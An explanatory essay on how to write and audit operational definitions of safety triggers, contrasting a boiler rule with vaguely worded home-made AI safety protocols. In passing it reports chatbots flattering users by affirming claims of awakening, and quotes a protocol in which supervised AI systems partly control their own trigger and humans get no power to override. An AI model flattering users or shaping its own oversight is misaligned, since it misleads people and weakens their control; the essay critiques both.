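# Operational definitions of safety triggers: how to write, test and audit them

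## What a safety trigger is and what it means to verify one

A safety trigger is the condition under which a safety rule requires a stated response. For example, a rule may require people to leave a building when there is smoke at a detector, or a mine crew to cut the power when methane rises above a set level. Factories, hospitals and railways have long used such rules, and AI developers and legislators now write them for AI systems. Verifying such a rule means checking that the system does what the rule requires. This requires a way to tell whether the condition held, which a rule can lack even when it looks complete on paper.

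### The parts of a safety rule

Suppose a notice on a boiler-room wall says, "If the gauge reads 10 bar or more, the operator on duty shuts off the burner within 60 seconds." (One bar is roughly the air pressure at sea level.) The trigger is a gauge reading of 10 bar or more. Its threshold, the measured value at which the trigger counts as met, is 10 bar. The response is shutting off the burner, the responsible party is the operator on duty, and the deadline is 60 seconds.

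The same boiler will have a pressure relief valve, which applies a safety rule mechanically. A spring holds a disc shut against the steam. When the steam pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and lets steam escape. If the spring is set for 12 bar, that pressure is the threshold and the escape of steam is the response, and no person has to do anything. A technician with a pump and a good gauge can test the valve on a bench in a few minutes, and a second technician who doubts the result can repeat the test.

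Leaving out any part of a rule causes problems. With no deadline, an operator who shuts off the burner an hour later has still complied. With no responsible party, three people can each assume that another has done it. A defect in the trigger also affects the deadline, because the 60 seconds start when the gauge reaches 10 bar. Without knowing when that happened, nobody can tell whether the operator was late.

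### Operational definitions

The number in the boiler rule is useful because everyone in the room knows how to read it off the gauge. An operational definition states the procedure by which anyone can decide whether a term applies. *The Logic of Modern Physics* (Bridgman, 1927), the best-known account of the idea, argues that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" and uses length as its main example.

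Bridgman wrote that we find the length of a house lot by laying a measuring rod along it with one end at the edge, marking where the other end falls, moving the rod forward in a straight line until its first end sits on the mark, and repeating. The length is the number of times we applied the rod. This description leaves out several precautions. The rod has to be at its standard temperature, or we have to correct for the difference. If we measure vertically, we have to correct for the way gravity distorts the rod. The rod also must not be a magnet. Bridgman thought it reasonable to leave a precaution unstated only where experience had shown that it made no difference to the result.

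Measuring a large tract of land with a rod is impractical, so surveyors measure one base line with a tape, sight distant points from its ends and calculate the other distances from the angles. This procedure depends on light travelling in straight lines, while measuring with a rod does not. Bridgman held that, strictly, it defines a second concept and should have a second name. He accepted that physicists use "length" for both, as long as the two procedures give the same figure, within experimental error, wherever both are possible.

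His own laboratory work had given him reason to worry about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to establish a series of new measures to know what pressures he had reached. Safety rules can have the same problem. If the dial in the boiler room stops at 16 bar, a trigger at 20 bar comes with no procedure for telling whether the pressure has reached it. Instruments are also most likely to be outside the range in which they were checked during an emergency.

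Psychologists took up the idea within a few years. Stanley Smith Stevens, also at Harvard, published two papers on it in 1935. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, quotes him as saying that a concept has empirical meaning "only if it stands for definite, concrete operations", and that the operations in scientific psychology are "public and repeatable". Bridgman, by contrast, held that science is essentially private and depends on each individual's own perception, as Green (1992) recounts in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*. A safety rule should follow Stevens's version. If an operator shuts off the burner whenever the boiler "feels wrong", an inspector can't repeat the procedure.

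Stevens and his fellow student Douglas McGregor both held that every operation comes down to telling things apart. In McGregor's example, which Verhaegh quotes, an object is 10 centimetres long when an observer can detect no difference in length between it and 10 centimetres of the scale. On this view, a term has an adequate definition only if we can physically distinguish the situations where it applies from those where it does not. A safety trigger must meet nearly the same requirement. Green describes how Stevens suggested settling disputes. If two observers cannot agree on whether a third person is angry, they can ask whether the behaviour is violent, and failing that, whether it is swift and sudden. They move to simpler observations until they agree on one.

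Strict operationalism, the view that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, has few defenders today; philosophers and psychologists commonly regard it as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A writer can state the procedure for measuring a concept without accepting that view.

### The construct and the procedure

A construct is what a definition is meant to capture. Green uses anger to show how a construct differs from the procedure used to measure it. Psychologists can't measure anger directly, so they measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it, such as blood pressure or loudness of voice. A proxy can wrongly indicate anger, as when climbing stairs raises a calm person's blood pressure, or miss it, since some people go quiet when they are furious.

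Green also describes a proxy that tracked its construct for a while and then stopped. In the 1930s, the psychologist Edward Tolman tried to measure hunger in rats by withholding food for a given number of hours and then counting how often a rat would run across an electrified grid to reach some. The count rose with time since feeding up to 48 hours, stayed near its maximum until 96 hours, and then fell. Equating hunger with the count would imply that a rat stops getting hungrier after two days and begins to recover after four, without eating anything. Green explains that the rats had reached the limit of their running ability at 48 hours, and that by 96 hours hunger had begun to exhaust them.

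In the boiler room, the construct is the danger of an explosion, and the procedure is reading a gauge. The gauge reading is usually a good guide to the danger. But a badly corroded shell might burst at 7 bar, well below the threshold, even if the operator had followed the notice exactly.

### Ambiguous, vague and undefined terms

People who call a rule "unclear" may mean that it is ambiguous, that it is vague, or that it uses an undefined term. The philosopher Herbert Feigl listed ambiguity and vagueness separately in a 1945 symposium on operational definitions. According to Green's summary, Feigl wanted such definitions to eliminate both, along with obscurity. Undefined terms need a separate category because the usual repairs don't fix them.

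An ambiguous term has more than one possible reading. The boiler notice avoids this by specifying the gauge, but suppose it had read "if the pressure is 10 bar or more". Engineers measure pressure relative to either the surrounding air (gauge pressure) or a vacuum (absolute pressure), and the two differ by about 1 bar. A boiler at 9.5 bar on the gauge is at about 10.5 bar absolute, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether the trigger had been met, even though each was applying a precise rule.

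A vague term has one reading but no clear boundary. With the trigger "if the pressure is high", everyone in the boiler room would agree that 1 bar is not high and that 40 bar is, but they would disagree somewhere around 9 or 10. A better gauge doesn't help, because the operator can know the pressure to three decimal places and still not know whether it is high.

An undefined term comes with no procedure, examples or boundary. Suppose the notice said "if the boiler is out of harmony". The term "high" at least had clear cases at both ends, but the operator cannot point to a boiler that is definitely in or out of harmony. Instructions to an AI system to halt on "symbolic ambiguity" or pause on "breath failure" have the same defect until their author defines those terms.

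Bridgman's book describes something close to each of these three faults, though he did not sort them under these names. He warned that using more than one set of operations for a concept can make the concept ambiguous. He called length "hazy" at the scale of atoms, where the measuring blocks have no definite edges. He also held that a question has meaning only if some operation could answer it. One of his examples of a meaningless question is whether everything in the solar system, including measuring rods, might be changing size together, since no measurement with a rod could detect the change.

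The repairs differ, which is the practical reason to keep the faults apart. Adding the word "gauge" cures the ambiguity. Vagueness needs a line, and whoever draws it at 10 bar will have to admit that 9.9 would have done nearly as well. For an undefined term the author first has to explain what they meant, and no amount of measuring by other people will supply that. It is easy to skip this step by attaching a number. "If disharmony exceeds 0.7" looks far more rigorous than "if the boiler is out of harmony", but until somebody explains what quantity the 0.7 refers to and how to obtain it, it is exactly as undefined as before. (Some writers on measurement use "ambiguity" for vagueness as well, so it is worth checking which one an author means.)

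### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system does what its written rule requires, while validation checks that the rule serves its intended purpose. Either check can pass when the other fails.

Suppose the manufacturer rated the boiler's shell for 12 bar, and the purpose of the notice is to keep the pressure below that. An inspector goes through a year of records and finds that on each of the four occasions when the gauge reached 10 bar, the operator had the burner off within 60 seconds. The rule passes verification. Now suppose that with the burner at full heat the pressure can climb by 1 bar every 20 seconds. An operator who takes the full minute allowed will shut off the burner at a pressure of

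10 bar + (60 s ÷ 20 s per bar) = 13 bar,

or would, if the relief valve had not opened at 12. The notice permits what it was supposed to prevent. No amount of further checking that operators obey it would bring this to light, because the mistake is in the deadline. The opposite failure is more familiar: the deadline is 20 seconds, which is short enough, and the operator is asleep.

Verification takes the rule as given, so the rule must be definite enough to compare with events. Validation requires both a definite rule and some knowledge of the danger itself, such as how fast the pressure rises and how much pressure the shell can withstand.

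### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity are properties of a definition, or of the measurement that applies it. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent applications give the same answer. Validity is how well the definition captures its construct.

Suppose nurses on a hospital ward must call a doctor when a patient's temperature reaches 38.0 °C. A patient's temperature is 37.0 °C, but five nurses using the same thermometer get readings of 39.0, 39.1, 38.9, 39.0 and 39.0. The thermometer is highly reliable, but it reads 2 degrees too high. All five nurses call the doctor, and their agreement shows only that they shared a thermometer, even though it looks like strong confirmation.

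With a different thermometer, the five nurses get readings of 35.8, 38.3, 36.6, 38.1 and 36.2. The average is exactly 37.0, so the thermometer has no consistent error, but two of the nurses call the doctor and three don't, for the same patient in the same state. An instrument that is right on average can still be useless for a rule that acts on single readings. Poor reliability therefore limits how valid a trigger can be in use, though good reliability does not guarantee validity.

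The two also require different evidence. The nurses can detect the scatter in the second thermometer from its readings alone. To detect the error in the first, they need something outside it, such as a water bath of known temperature. Strict operationalism leaves no room for that error. Edwin Boring, who taught Stevens, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. If temperature were likewise whatever this thermometer reads, the thermometer could never be wrong. Green points out that most people would call an electronic watch a better measure of time than a spring-driven one, which makes sense only if there is a time beyond what either watch shows.

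If the ward uses temperature as a proxy for infection, even a perfect thermometer will miss some seriously infected patients, because they never run a fever.

### What evidence would have to settle

Suppose an inspector finds that the operator never shut off the burner in the past year. Under the 10-bar rule, she checks the pressure record. If the gauge never reached 10 bar, nobody broke or tested the rule. If it reached 10 bar at 3:12 one morning in March and the burner stayed on, she knows that the rule failed and when.

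Under the rule about harmony, the same log and pressure record don't help her. One person can claim that the boiler was in harmony all year, another that it was out of harmony every night and the operator ignored it, and nothing in the records counts against either claim. A log full of shutdowns wouldn't help either, since each could have been a correct response or a false alarm. What must a safety rule contain for evidence to settle whether it worked or failed?

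## Reading a protocol whose triggers are undefined

Evidence can settle whether a safety rule worked only if someone can tell when its trigger held. "Halt on symbolic ambiguity" and "pause on breath failure" give a reader no way to tell. No published protocol appears to contain both phrases, so they are best treated as sample wordings. They are typical, though, of a kind of document that became common in 2025: the home-made AI safety protocol, often written with a chatbot, in a vocabulary of breath, spirals, symbols and recursion. (In mathematics and programming, recursion means applying a procedure to its own output. In these documents it can mean almost any kind of looping or self-reference.)

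### Where these documents come from

LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, received a steady stream of such writing. In July 2025 one of its moderators wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies in discovering some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed a lower average of about 8 a day for the month before, up from less than 1. About eight months later the moderator reported far fewer such posts and more write-ups of plausible-sounding machine-learning experiments.

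The moderator had asked for an essay addressed to these users, and another member wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*. One experience it describes is discovering, together with a chatbot, a new framework for AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), "often involving evolution or recursion". The essay explains that a chatbot starts out as a text predictor, extremely good at inferring from small clues what kind of text it is continuing, and that its developer then trains it to give answers people rate highly. A user who asks leading questions about awakening therefore tends to get answers about awakening. For the same reason, a user who asks for a safety protocol would probably get something laid out like one, with a version number, a list of roles and numbered rules, whether or not anybody could apply the rules.

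Lopez (2025) gives the fullest account of the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit users' accounts. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sharp rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, and Lopez suspected that an update on 27 March was responsible. Typically, a user reported in April that their chatbot had awakened, posted a manifesto on its behalf in May and had started a project by June, such as a website, a prompt for producing similar personas in other chatbots, or a long treatise on spirals and recursion. Some users published protocols for bringing about a successor to the present civilisation. Many messages consisted partly or entirely of emoji and alchemical symbols.

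This is one person's reading of public accounts, without a systematic sample. Lopez's title refers to a theory that chatbot personas spread in ways that harm their users, and several readers disputed that theory. The description of the documents doesn't depend on it, and anyone can read the documents.

### The Safety Signal Protocol

*The Safety Signal Protocol (v0.1)*, by PomeloFlimsy6677 and Single_Insect_6348, sets out five rules, or "tenets", for people who post about such experiences. It is partly meant to support people in "emotional destabilization", so it matters whether someone following it would notice a person in that state.

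The tenet called "Breath First" tells the sender to breathe before any transmission: at least three slow inhales of four counts, three exhales of six counts and a moment of silence. The trigger is that someone is about to send a message, and an onlooker could count the response. If one count lasts a second, the breathing takes

3 × 4 s + 3 × 6 s = 30 s,

plus the silence. The authors don't specify the length of a count or a moment, or whether a one-word reply is a transmission. These gaps are easy to repair, and even without repairs the rule is definite enough to break. Someone who posts two long messages five seconds apart has not done the breathing in between.

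Another tenet requires every transmission to contain a reminder to breathe, a statement of presence such as "you are not alone", or an offer of stillness. Anyone can check this by reading the transmission, and the protocol itself meets the requirement, since one of its closing lines is "You are not alone." The tenet on clarity is looser because its limit on message length, "no longer than necessary", is vague, but it also requires a grounding phrase such as "return to breath", which a reader can search for.

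The daily limit of one long post, three short ones, or one supportive conversation is harder to check than the breathing, because it applies only to someone "operating within an Echo Node". The protocol defines an Echo Node as a person or post that relays "resonant experience without distortion or ego-claim". A member who posts ten times in a day may or may not have broken the limit, since the number of posts doesn't show whether the member was operating within an Echo Node. The last tenet encourages a weekly day without posting. A posting history would show whether someone took one, but skipping it would not be a violation because the day is only encouraged.

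The protocol exists to deal with "Spiral Drift", which the authors define as "Recursive or emotional destabilization due to overwhelming signal without integration." This definition replaces one unexplained term with several. It also specifies a cause, so someone in severe distress after losing a job would not be in drift, because the distress did not come from "signal". An observer would have to establish both that a person was destabilised and that overwhelming signal was the cause, but the authors never explain how to recognise signal or how much of it is overwhelming.

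The response to drift is much clearer. The protocol's list of symbols includes a broken-heart emoji as a "Drift warning (self or others)", and anyone can see whether a member has posted it, but not whether they should have. The list only recommends the emoji, makes no one responsible for posting it and sets no deadline. The protocol leaves "Emergency Drift Recovery Scripts" to a future version, so even a correct warning leads to no further action. An inspector could confirm that every member had breathed for the full 30 seconds before every post without learning whether the group had noticed a member in trouble.

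In other documents the response is defective too. A reader's comment under a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that did not write the text, contains a "Human Assurance Protocol" for three "sovereign" AI systems. It lists three conditions under which humans may start an emergency procedure: all three systems emit "distress glyphs", a guardian AI "fails to ascend", and someone detects an "external anomaly". The list has no "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether one condition is enough. The supervised systems emit the distress glyphs themselves, so they control part of the trigger. According to a closing clause, the protocol exists "solely to reassure human observers" and gives them no power to override anything, so defining the triggers better would not let humans intervene.

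### A halting function without measurements

Mathematical notation can make an undefined trigger harder to spot. One post that LessWrong's moderators rejected presents a symbolic model of how chatbots interpret recursive inputs. It uses ϖ for the chatbot's internal symbolic state, Δ for an input, and R(ϖ, Δ) for an operator that updates the state. Recursion continues until a bounded "interpretive field" is full or a halting function fires:

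H(ϖ) ∈ {Continue, Halt}.

This line gives the two possible outputs of H, but no rule for choosing between them. A halting function for the boiler in the earlier example would be

H(p) = Halt if p ≥ 10 bar, and Continue otherwise,

where p is the reading on the gauge. It has the same two outputs, along with a rule for choosing and an instrument for obtaining p. We could just as easily write H(h) ∈ {Continue, Halt}, with h for the boiler's harmony, and be no better off than before.

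A companion post, which draws on the same repository of materials, gives the recursion as R(n) = R(n−1) + Δ(n) and the halting condition as "Halt if Δ exceeds field". Suppose the field has size 10, each input has size 4, and R starts at zero. Read literally, the condition never holds, because no single input exceeds 10. If the author meant the running total, which goes 4, 8, 12, the process halts at the third step. The author could clear up this ambiguity in a sentence. But the numbers here are invented, because neither post explains how to get a 4 from a prompt or a 10 from a field.

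The missing measurement can change an answer even when the formula is complete. On the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a contributor to the thread *Symbolic Residue* proposes a way to dampen "semantic overload":

γ = log(N/w + 1), A = 1 − γ/N.

Here N is "symbolic intensity", w is "symbolic weight" and A is the share of the signal that the system absorbs. Suppose two people rate the same prompt as middling on both N and w, but the first uses a scale up to 10 (N = w = 5) and the second a scale up to 100 (N = w = 50). Using natural logarithms, both get γ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the first then finds A ≈ 0.86 and the second A ≈ 0.99. Although they agree about the prompt and the formula, the first concludes that about ten times as much signal gets through. The formula also breaks down when N is zero. The contributor added the 1 to protect that case, and it keeps γ finite, but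 calculating A then requires dividing zero by zero.

The halting model paper also reports experiments on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to the paper, all four went through one cycle of recursion when given a symbolic input called Artifact A, then did nothing when they received it again. With Artifact B, they went through two cycles and "collapsed". With a control that had the same layout as B but lacked the recursive operator, they only recognised the symbols. The author ran each test in a fresh session and published the inputs and transcripts. Using a control and publishing the transcripts are both good practice.

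Neither post gives a criterion for recursion, halting or collapse in a chatbot's reply. Every reply ends, so every transcript, including the control's, could be counted as containing a halt. The posts don't report the number of runs, and they mention no judge other than the author, who knew which input was which and what was supposed to happen. Artifact A also contained the halting condition, including the word "Halt". A chatbot that writes about halting after reading that may just be continuing the text, even though the author describes the inputs as free of instructions.

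The finding that an artifact works only once is similarly unclear, because the posts don't record whether the second use came in the same session or a fresh one. If it was the same session, the chatbot had its first answer in context and could avoid repeating it. If it was a fresh session, something would have had to carry the effect over, such as a feature that stores past chats. The transcripts might contain an interesting regularity, but a reader would have to decide what to count before looking for it.

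### What the sample phrases could mean

A reader can identify most undefined triggers by asking five questions: what is observed, who observes it, on what scale, over what period, and what would count as the condition being absent. The boiler notice covers all five. The operator on duty reads a gauge, in bar, at any moment of the shift, and any reading below 10 means the condition is absent. "Pause on breath failure" leaves all five open, and the possible answers depend on what "breath" means.

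The most literal reading is that a person has stopped breathing properly. A nurse or a chest sensor could detect that by counting breaths per minute, but a chatbot that receives only text could not. In the Safety Signal Protocol, breath is an exercise, so a failure would be skipping it. *Driftfield Ecology*, a post about drawing unusual replies from GPT-4 and Gemini, recommends "slow, breath-aware" prompts. Breath there refers to the pace of a conversation, and failure might be a loss of pauses. *Integration Effigy*, a manual for "Relational AI Breath Tuning", aims to train AI systems "to breathe relationally rather than perform computationally", which makes breath a quality of the system's conduct. *The Breather Syndrome of Overtrained Models* (2025) uses "breath-looping" for fluent text that circles a topic without resolving it. An engineer who had read none of these might take breath to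 mean the signal a program sends every few seconds to show that it is still running, and failure to mean a missed signal.

These readings give different answers about the same event. Suppose a user stops typing for ten minutes. Breath has failed if it means a periodic signal supplied by the user's typing, but not if it means a pause in the conversation, because the ten minutes are such a pause. On the medical reading, the answer depends on whether the user has collapsed or just stepped away.

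"Symbolic ambiguity" has at least three readings. It could refer to a sentence with two meanings, such as "I'm thinking about ending it", which might be about suicide or about ending a lease. *When Safety Filters Abandon Users* reports that keywords in such messages set off crisis responses before the chatbot had asked what the user meant. It could also refer to a symbol that different people use differently. *Fractal Framing* warns about this for emoji with personal meanings, and proposes a translation layer between users. Or it could refer to notation with two conventions. *Echo Log #002* (PomeloFlimsy6677 and Single_Insect_6348, 2025) is dated 06/01/2025, which is 1 June to an American and 6 January to most Europeans.

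Choosing one of these readings settles what to observe, but leaves other questions open. One is whether the system, its operator or the user judges the ambiguity. Another is whether they judge a word, a message or a whole conversation, since an early ambiguity often disappears by the end. The hardest question is what would count as having no symbolic ambiguity. Nearly every English sentence has a second reading if we look for one, so a system that halted on any ambiguity would hardly run. If a system never halted, its developer could defend it by claiming that context had always settled the meaning. To rule out either system, someone would need a message that definitely contained symbolic ambiguity and one that definitely did not, and the phrase doesn't identify either kind.

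### Why an undefined trigger cannot be verified as written

A safety response can occur when its trigger was not met, or fail to occur when it was. To find either error, an inspector compares a record of responses with a record of when the trigger was met. If the trigger is undefined, the inspector has only the record of responses and cannot make this comparison.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 conversations under the rule "pause on breath failure", without defining "breath failure", and the system pauses in 40 of them. The log is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 40 wrong pauses and anywhere from 0 to 960 missed ones, so the system could have been right every time or wrong every time. Running more conversations only widens these ranges. If the trigger were merely vague, such as "pause if the user is very upset", an inspector could at least check the clear cases.

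A definition of "breath failure" can only be used to check the system if it comes from somewhere other than the behaviour under test. The developer might argue that the system must already have some test for breath failure, since something in its code or training made it pause 40 times and not 41. With enough work, an engineer might find out what that was, but the finding would be a description of what the system does. If the developer then adopted it as the meaning of "breath failure", the system would pass automatically, just as a thermometer can't be wrong if temperature is defined as whatever it reads.

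This argument applies only to the rule as written. If the author later defines breath failure, other people can check the amended rule, perhaps against the old log. The argument also doesn't show that the author had nothing in mind, or that following the protocol does harm. Thirty seconds of slow breathing before posting may well calm people down, and a group could adopt it for that reason without claiming to detect anything.

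### The reply that insiders know it when they see it

Defenders of such a protocol can answer that the condition is real and that people with the right experience recognise it. A post by retreat000 (2025), in *EchoSeed*, openly makes this argument. Its "Collapse Law 001" permits an AI system to act only if there is closure, coherence and "trustability", which includes being auditable. The accompanying repository contains a short statement and a licence, and deliberately omits code. retreat000 writes that readers with whom the idea resonates will "know what to do".

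The reply is worth considering, because people often recognise things they can't define. A boiler operator with thirty years' experience might hear that something is wrong before any gauge shows it. If she listened to twenty boilers, wrote down which ones were faulty, and a mechanic then took them apart and found she was right, we would have good reason to believe her without an explanation of how she did it.

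Insiders who claim to recognise drift could take a similar test. They would independently judge the same conversations, including some from people whom nobody suspects of drift, because two judges who answer "drift" every time will agree perfectly. To pass, the insiders would have to agree more often than they would by guessing. Even then, they could share an error, as the five nurses with the faulty thermometer did. If drift is a kind of destabilisation, the people judged to be in drift should also fare worse over the following weeks, on some measure that the insiders don't control.

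If they passed, the protocol could name these people and define drift as present when they, working separately, judge that it is. The rule would then be checkable, but it would work only while one of them was available.

The published evidence falls far short of this. In *Echo Log #002*, Single_Insect_6348 reads the Safety Signal Protocol and declares that "all tenets were verified", with the roles of its members "confirmed by field match, not ego". The protocol already credits the same user as a collaborator, and the log describes no case that the two writers judged independently. They agreed on the wording of a definition, but they could still disagree about every person they might apply it to.

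Lopez ran something closer to a real test by giving several chatbots one message made of emoji and symbols, with no context except that its intended reader was an AI. Chatbots should therefore have been best placed to understand it. Their readings shared some broad themes, such as cycles, awareness and community, but differed in the details. Gemini 2.5 Pro took one line to mean that the void must not be "treated as a variable to be tested", while Kimi K2 took what seems to be the same line as advice to enter empty space "like a lab". Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning. Lopez concluded that the message communicated something, but that "the fidelity is rather poor". The test was informal, with one message and some follow-up questions, and Lopez had to repeat parts of it after miscopying the text. Even so, a halt instruction in such symbols would be risky if one reader might take it as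 an instruction to proceed.

A chatbot's endorsement of a protocol is weaker evidence still. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns that a chatbot infers what response the user is hoping for, so its enthusiasm depends little on the quality of the idea. A single text written under a protocol doesn't show that the protocol works, either. *R0 as the Default State*, a post that a person and a chatbot wrote together, promotes a protocol under which the chatbot pauses before answering, and cites its own writing as a small example of the claimed effect. A reader would need at least a second version of the post, written without the pause, to see whether the pause made any difference.

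Home-made documents can define their terms more precisely than this. In *AABC Ch1*, a draft manual of behavioural disorders in an AI agent, a bug is a defect that the same input reproduces. A single wrong output is a failure, and it becomes a disorder only if the behaviour recurs at a rate above 0.3 when its trigger is present. An agent that repeats itself on 4 of 10 such occasions exceeds the threshold, but 3 of 10 is not enough. The manual's highest grade of evidence is a timestamped log, an independent witness and a remedy that someone has tried, with the result. A sceptic could question the 0.3 threshold or ask what counts as repeating, but would know to count how often the behaviour recurs when the trigger is present.

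## Writing a definition that someone else can apply

Defining a trigger so that a stranger can apply it takes nine decisions, which are easiest to make in order because most depend on earlier ones. Suppose a notice on a clinic's vaccine fridge reads, "Discard the vaccines if the fridge gets too warm." A temporary nurse who finds the door ajar on a Monday morning would have to guess whether to discard them.

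### Nine decisions

The author should begin by naming the construct and the harm. Heat gradually weakens a vaccine, so the construct is loss of potency, and the harm is that a patient catches a disease despite the injection. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes harm from hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm, and from risk, which includes the likelihood and severity of the outcome. In the vaccine example, the hazard is a warm fridge. An author who doesn't name the construct and the harm has nothing to validate the rule against, and can easily overlook a second hazard that leads to the same harm, such as freezing, which also ruins many vaccines but isn't covered by the notice.

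Nobody in the clinic can see potency, so the author has to choose something observable in its place. Temperature is the obvious proxy, but the author also has to specify whether it means the temperature of the air in the fridge or of the liquid in the vials. The air warms up soon after someone opens the door, while the liquid takes much longer. Without that choice, one nurse may correctly report 11 °C from the air while another correctly reports 5 °C from the liquid.

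The author should next name the instrument, such as a digital thermometer on the middle shelf with its probe in a small bottle of glycol, a liquid that warms about as slowly as a vial does. The author should also state how often somebody checks it against a second thermometer. Otherwise, when a reading looks odd, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the fridge or the thermometer. If a trigger relies on an AI model's judgement, the instrument includes the model version and the exact prompt.

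The definition also needs to state the unit being judged, which here could be a vial, a shelf or the whole fridge. For an AI system, it could be a message, a session, a user or a model. Without a fixed unit, people could report very different rates from the same log. If a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and 40 messages in 40 different conversations meet the trigger, the rate is 0.2% of messages or 4% of conversations. Khlaaf also recommends writing down the operating conditions a system is designed for. A rule for a fridge in a clinic may not suit a cool box in a van.

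The threshold needs a time window. Clinics usually store vaccines between 2 and 8 °C, so the author might choose "above 8.0 °C for 30 minutes". With no threshold the trigger is vague, and with no window a single stray reading could condemn the whole stock. The window itself can be ambiguous. If the probe goes above 8 °C six times in a day for 10 minutes each, it has been too warm for an hour in total but never for 30 minutes without a break. (Choosing the number by comparing how often each candidate gives a wrong answer is a separate job, for which the author needs data.)

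The author also has to name who decides. "The vaccines shall be discarded" doesn't say who discards them. Textbooks on requirements advise against the passive voice for this reason, as *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) explains. The evidence that the passive does damage is mixed. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) describes a study in which experts found most passive sentences unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information. In an experiment with students, passive requirements led to more missing links in the students' models of a system, but not to more missing actors. The document has to name the person somewhere, though not necessarily in the same sentence. In the fridge example, the nurse on duty could decide whether the trigger has been met, and a pharmacist could decide whether to throw the vaccines away.

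Authors probably forget missing data more often than anything else. Suppose the thermometer's battery dies on Saturday and someone replaces it on Monday. The clinic could treat the gap as a warm spell, treat it as normal, or set the vaccines aside until the manufacturer advises. If the rule doesn't cover gaps, whoever is on duty will choose under pressure not to waste expensive stock, and may treat the gap as normal, so that the trigger isn't met even if the vaccines got too warm.

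The response needs a deadline and a starting point from which to measure it. Glinz (2020), in *Requirements Engineering I*, gives the example of a turnstile that must receive an unlocking command within 100 milliseconds of the system sensing a valid card. An engineer can record when both events happen. "Within 15 minutes of noticing" is much weaker, because the clock never starts if the nurse doesn't look at the thermometer.

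Finally, the clinic should record every temperature reading, including those from days with no alarm, along with the time of each response and the name of the responder. If it kept records only of alarms, an inspector could look for false alarms but not for missed ones.

The notice on the fridge might now read:

"If the glycol probe reads above 8.0 °C for 30 minutes without a break, or gives no reading for 30 minutes, the nurse on duty shall move every vial in this fridge to the quarantine box within 15 minutes and phone the pharmacist, who shall decide whether to discard them. The thermometer shall sound an alarm at the 30-minute mark and store a reading every minute. The nurse shall write the time of the move in the fridge log and sign the entry."

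This is a lot to put on a fridge door, and it still leaves out freezing. But the temporary nurse could follow it.

### What requirements engineers expect

Requirements engineering is the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must do. Its main international standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018). ISO completed a review in April 2025 and confirmed this edition. The standard defines a condition as a "measurable qualitative or quantitative attribute" that indicates when a requirement applies. By that definition, "halt on symbolic ambiguity" contains no condition because it doesn't specify a measurable attribute.

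An individual requirement should be necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming. Modern Requirements, a software vendor, describes a complete requirement as one that includes every threshold and condition a reader would need. According to INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, a singular requirement states one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor, and a conforming one follows an approved pattern and style. The word "shall" marks an obligation, but *ReqSeek* (2026) points out that a sentence with such a keyword is a requirement only if it also states something verifiable.

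ISO uses the term "requirements verification" for checking whether requirements are well formed. An author can do this at a desk, before anyone verifies that a system meets the requirements.

The standard also lists wording to avoid. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) goes through the list in the 2011 edition and gives an example of each kind.

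| Wording to avoid | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly" |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "almost always", "significant" |
| Loopholes | "as far as possible" |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | "sufficient" accuracy |
| Superlatives | the "highest" resolution |
| Comparatives | "more exact" information |
| Negative statements | the system must "not" sign users off |
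| Vague pronouns | a "which" that could refer to either of two things |
| Incomplete references | a cited document that the reader has no way to find |

One of their examples is itself a trigger: if some quality is "too low", the system must write a fault to its error memory. The researchers built a program to find eight of the nine kinds, leaving out incomplete references, and tried it on documents from three companies and a university. On average, 59% of the passages it flagged were real instances, and it found 82% of all real instances. They regard a flagged word as a symptom for a person to judge. That seems right, because some of the flagged wording, such as negative statements, is hard to avoid in safety rules.

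Exceptions need the same judgement. *Guideline*, a Clemson University page on common pitfalls, objects to a rule that a fire alarm shall always sound when someone detects smoke, "unless the alarm is being tested or the engineer has suppressed the alarm". An inspector could check the first exception against a test schedule. The second lets the engineer suppress the alarm at any time, for any reason, without breaking the rule. A trigger usually needs "if" or "when", although the page lists both as dangerous words.

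The most widely taught sentence patterns are built on those two words. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a paper that engineers at Rolls-Royce published in 2009, proposed five templates. Here they are with examples from the boiler room:

| Type | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | The system shall respond | The boiler shall keep its pressure below 12 bar. |
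| Event | When an event occurs, the system shall respond | When the operator presses "start", the controller shall open the fuel valve. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If something unwanted happens, then the system shall respond | If the gauge reads 10 bar or more, then the operator shall shut off the burner. |
| State | While in a state, the system shall respond | While the burner is lit, the controller shall record the pressure every second. |
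| Optional feature | Where a feature is present, the system shall respond | Where the boiler has a second burner, the operator shall shut off both. |

Authors can combine the templates. In the paper's example, when a pilot commands reverse thrust, the control system must allow the thrust reverser to open while the aircraft is on the ground and prevent it from opening while the aircraft is in flight.

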